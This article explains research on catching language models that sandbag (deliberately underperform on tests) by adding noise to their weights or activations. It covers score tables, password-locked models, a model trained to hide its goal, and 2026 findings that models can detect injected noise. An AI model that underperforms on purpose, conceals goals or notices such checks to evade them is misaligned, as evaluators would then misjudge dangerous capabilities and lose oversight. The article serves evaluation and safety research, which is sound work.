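A model may recognise even a realistic test and deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer might then release a model that can help make a weapon but seemed unable to when tested. Testers can try to detect sandbagging with noise injection, which adds small random numbers to the model's weights or to its activations (the numbers the network calculates on the way to an answer). Some researchers call this fuzzing too, although it changes the model rather than the input.

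Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* that if a model is doing its best, damaging its weights with noise should almost never make it much better. If it is sandbagging, the noise may disrupt whatever lowers its score before destroying the underlying knowledge. As the noise increases, an honest model might go from 80% to 75% and then to 50%, while a sandbagging one might rise from 30% to 60% before it also falls. This amounts to a metamorphic relation in which more noise should not substantially raise the score.

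They tested six open models with about 4 to 70 billion weights on four-choice questions covering school science (AI2), general knowledge and problem-solving (MMLU), and hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security (WMDP). To produce sandbagging, they instructed the models to answer incorrectly. They then added noise to every weight, increasing it in 100 small steps to a level where performance typically collapsed, and repeated this with five sets of random numbers. The table shows the best score at any noise level divided by the score without noise.

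| Sandbagging model | AI2 | WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1.97 | 1.18 | 1.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.44 | 2.48 | 1.52 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1.39 | 1.76 | 1.27 |
| Phi-3-small | 1.54 | 1.20 | 1.51 |
| Phi-3-medium | 10.29 | 2.58 | 2.25 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2.74 | 2.04 | 1.56 |

With normal instructions, the same models' ratio never exceeded 1.08. The ratio can rise above 1 by luck because the tester picks the best of about 500 noisy scores, so a small rise isn't suspicious. Tice and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the five smaller models' results, and it correctly classified all nine cases in a separate test.

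A high ratio doesn't necessarily mean that the noise restored the model's full ability. Since no score can exceed 100%, Phi-3-medium must have scored below 10% on AI2 without noise, even though random guessing would score 25%. Noise that made its answers random would therefore have more than doubled its score. A model that sandbagged less obviously would score something believable, such as 40%, and random answers would lower that score.

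Tice and colleagues acknowledge that a model following an instruction to fail may be easier to disrupt than one that learned to underperform during training. They also expect the effect to be weaker on harder tasks, such as writing code, because noise is more likely to break a complicated ability. The final version of the paper, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2025), partly addresses the first concern by showing that noise restored the full performance of Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion weights, in a setting where it underperformed without being told to.

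### Passwords and hidden goals

Fabien Roger, a co-author of the final version, ran further experiments in 2025 that added noise to activations, mostly in the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. In one, he gave the model example questions in which a small square marked the correct answer, then a question in which the square marked a wrong answer. Qwen usually chose the marked answer and, when asked why, usually didn't mention the square. With noise, it mentioned the square more often. It never mentioned squares when the examples contained none, so the noise wasn't simply making it talk about squares.

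Roger also told Qwen to answer like a toddler who can't count. Noise clearly improved the model's arithmetic when it had to answer immediately, but helped only moderately when it could reason step by step.

The results were much weaker for a password-locked model, whose developers had trained it to solve mathematics problems properly only when the prompt contained a password. Roger tried to use noise to recover this ability without the password on 32 problems. Noise didn't help at all when the model always chose its most likely next token, and even the best of 100 noise patterns helped only slightly when the model sampled tokens randomly. He then used noise to find good solutions and trained the model on them, but this never really worked better than the same training without noise.

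One likely reason is that a written solution needs many correct steps in a row, while a multiple-choice answer needs only one letter. Another researcher still recovered some of the ability in a password-locked mathematics model by using an algorithm to search for an effective change to the activations instead of choosing one at random. Accuracy rose from 3% to 23%.

Noise might also help uncover hidden goals. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes training a model to pursue a goal and conceal it, then trying various ways to uncover the goal. Samuel Marks, a co-author, later reported that at the best noise strength they tried, the model revealed its goal in about 0.7% of its answers to questions such as what might explain its quirky behaviour, compared with 0.1–0.2% without noise.

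That is roughly a fivefold increase, which the team considered small. A tester would need about 430 answers with noise, or about 2,000 without, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one revealing answer. Marks warns against drawing a general conclusion, mainly because the team had specifically trained the model not to reveal anything related to its goal. That training may have produced something like a reflex, which noise could leave intact even if it disrupts more complicated reasoning about what to hide. The team also tried only one way of adding noise, applying the same random change throughout the text at the middle layers of the network.

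### What an odd statement is worth

In that experiment, the researchers already knew the goal, so they could pick out the answers that revealed it. An auditor who doesn't know the goal has to find those answers among the other strange things a model produces under noise. Suppose 1,000 noisy answers include seven that describe the real goal and 50 that describe goals the model doesn't have. The auditor then has 57 apparent confessions, and an innocent model might also produce 50 false ones.

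The auditor also needs to know how often a similar model without the goal makes the same statement under the same noise, which comparing the same model with and without noise doesn't show. If a model with the goal is only twice as likely to make the statement, the statement raises the probability that the model has the goal from 1% to about 2%.

Correct answers to difficult questions are better evidence, because noise rarely produces them by accident. If a model that supposedly can't do calculus solves 20 hard calculus problems in a row under noise, it can do calculus. A statement about a hidden goal needs a separate check. The auditor can work out what the goal would make the model do and look for that behaviour in new tests without noise.

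### Whether models can detect the noise

A sandbagging model that noticed the noise might keep underperforming on purpose. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, published in April 2026 by Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues at the research organisation LawZero, reports that some models can detect such noise. The team tested four open models with 8 to 32 billion weights. They showed each model two sentences, disturbed its activations during one of them, and asked it which one. Half the experiments used Gaussian noise, which adds random numbers to the activations, and half used dropout, which sets some activations to zero.

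With a strong enough disturbance, every model was right at least about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The two Qwen models reached 100%.

The researchers also checked whether the noise made the models more likely to pick the disturbed sentence, whatever the question. They again disturbed one of two sentences but asked something easy, such as which was about animals. A model that always picked the disturbed sentence would have been right half the time, but accuracy stayed above 95% over a range of strengths at which the models could also detect the disturbance. For Gaussian noise in Llama-3.1-8B, this range was only 0.01 to 0.011, so the control is less convincing there.

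Naming the type of disturbance was much harder. Only Qwen3-32B showed signs of this without examples, and it tended strongly to answer "dropout". At the highest strengths, it identified 99.2% of the dropout cases but only 15.5% of the noise cases, or about 57% overall. It did better when the options were "masking" and "jitter", which mean roughly the same things. Its answers didn't follow this pattern with unrelated labels such as "rotation" and "permutation", so it may partly link the labels to the disturbances they describe.

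These experiments were much easier for the models than noticing a sandbagging test would be. The prompt told them to look for a disturbance and gave them two options, and one sentence was left undisturbed for comparison. Tice and colleagues add noise to all the weights, so the model has no undisturbed state to compare with. The LawZero results don't show that a model would notice noise unprompted, conclude that it was being tested, or change its behaviour. They also don't cover models with more than 32 billion weights.

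Fornasiere and colleagues are more concerned about training, where some developers use dropout. A model that could recognise dropout might learn to behave differently during training than in use. They consider dropout a relatively easy signal to remove, unlike the differences between test conversations and real ones.
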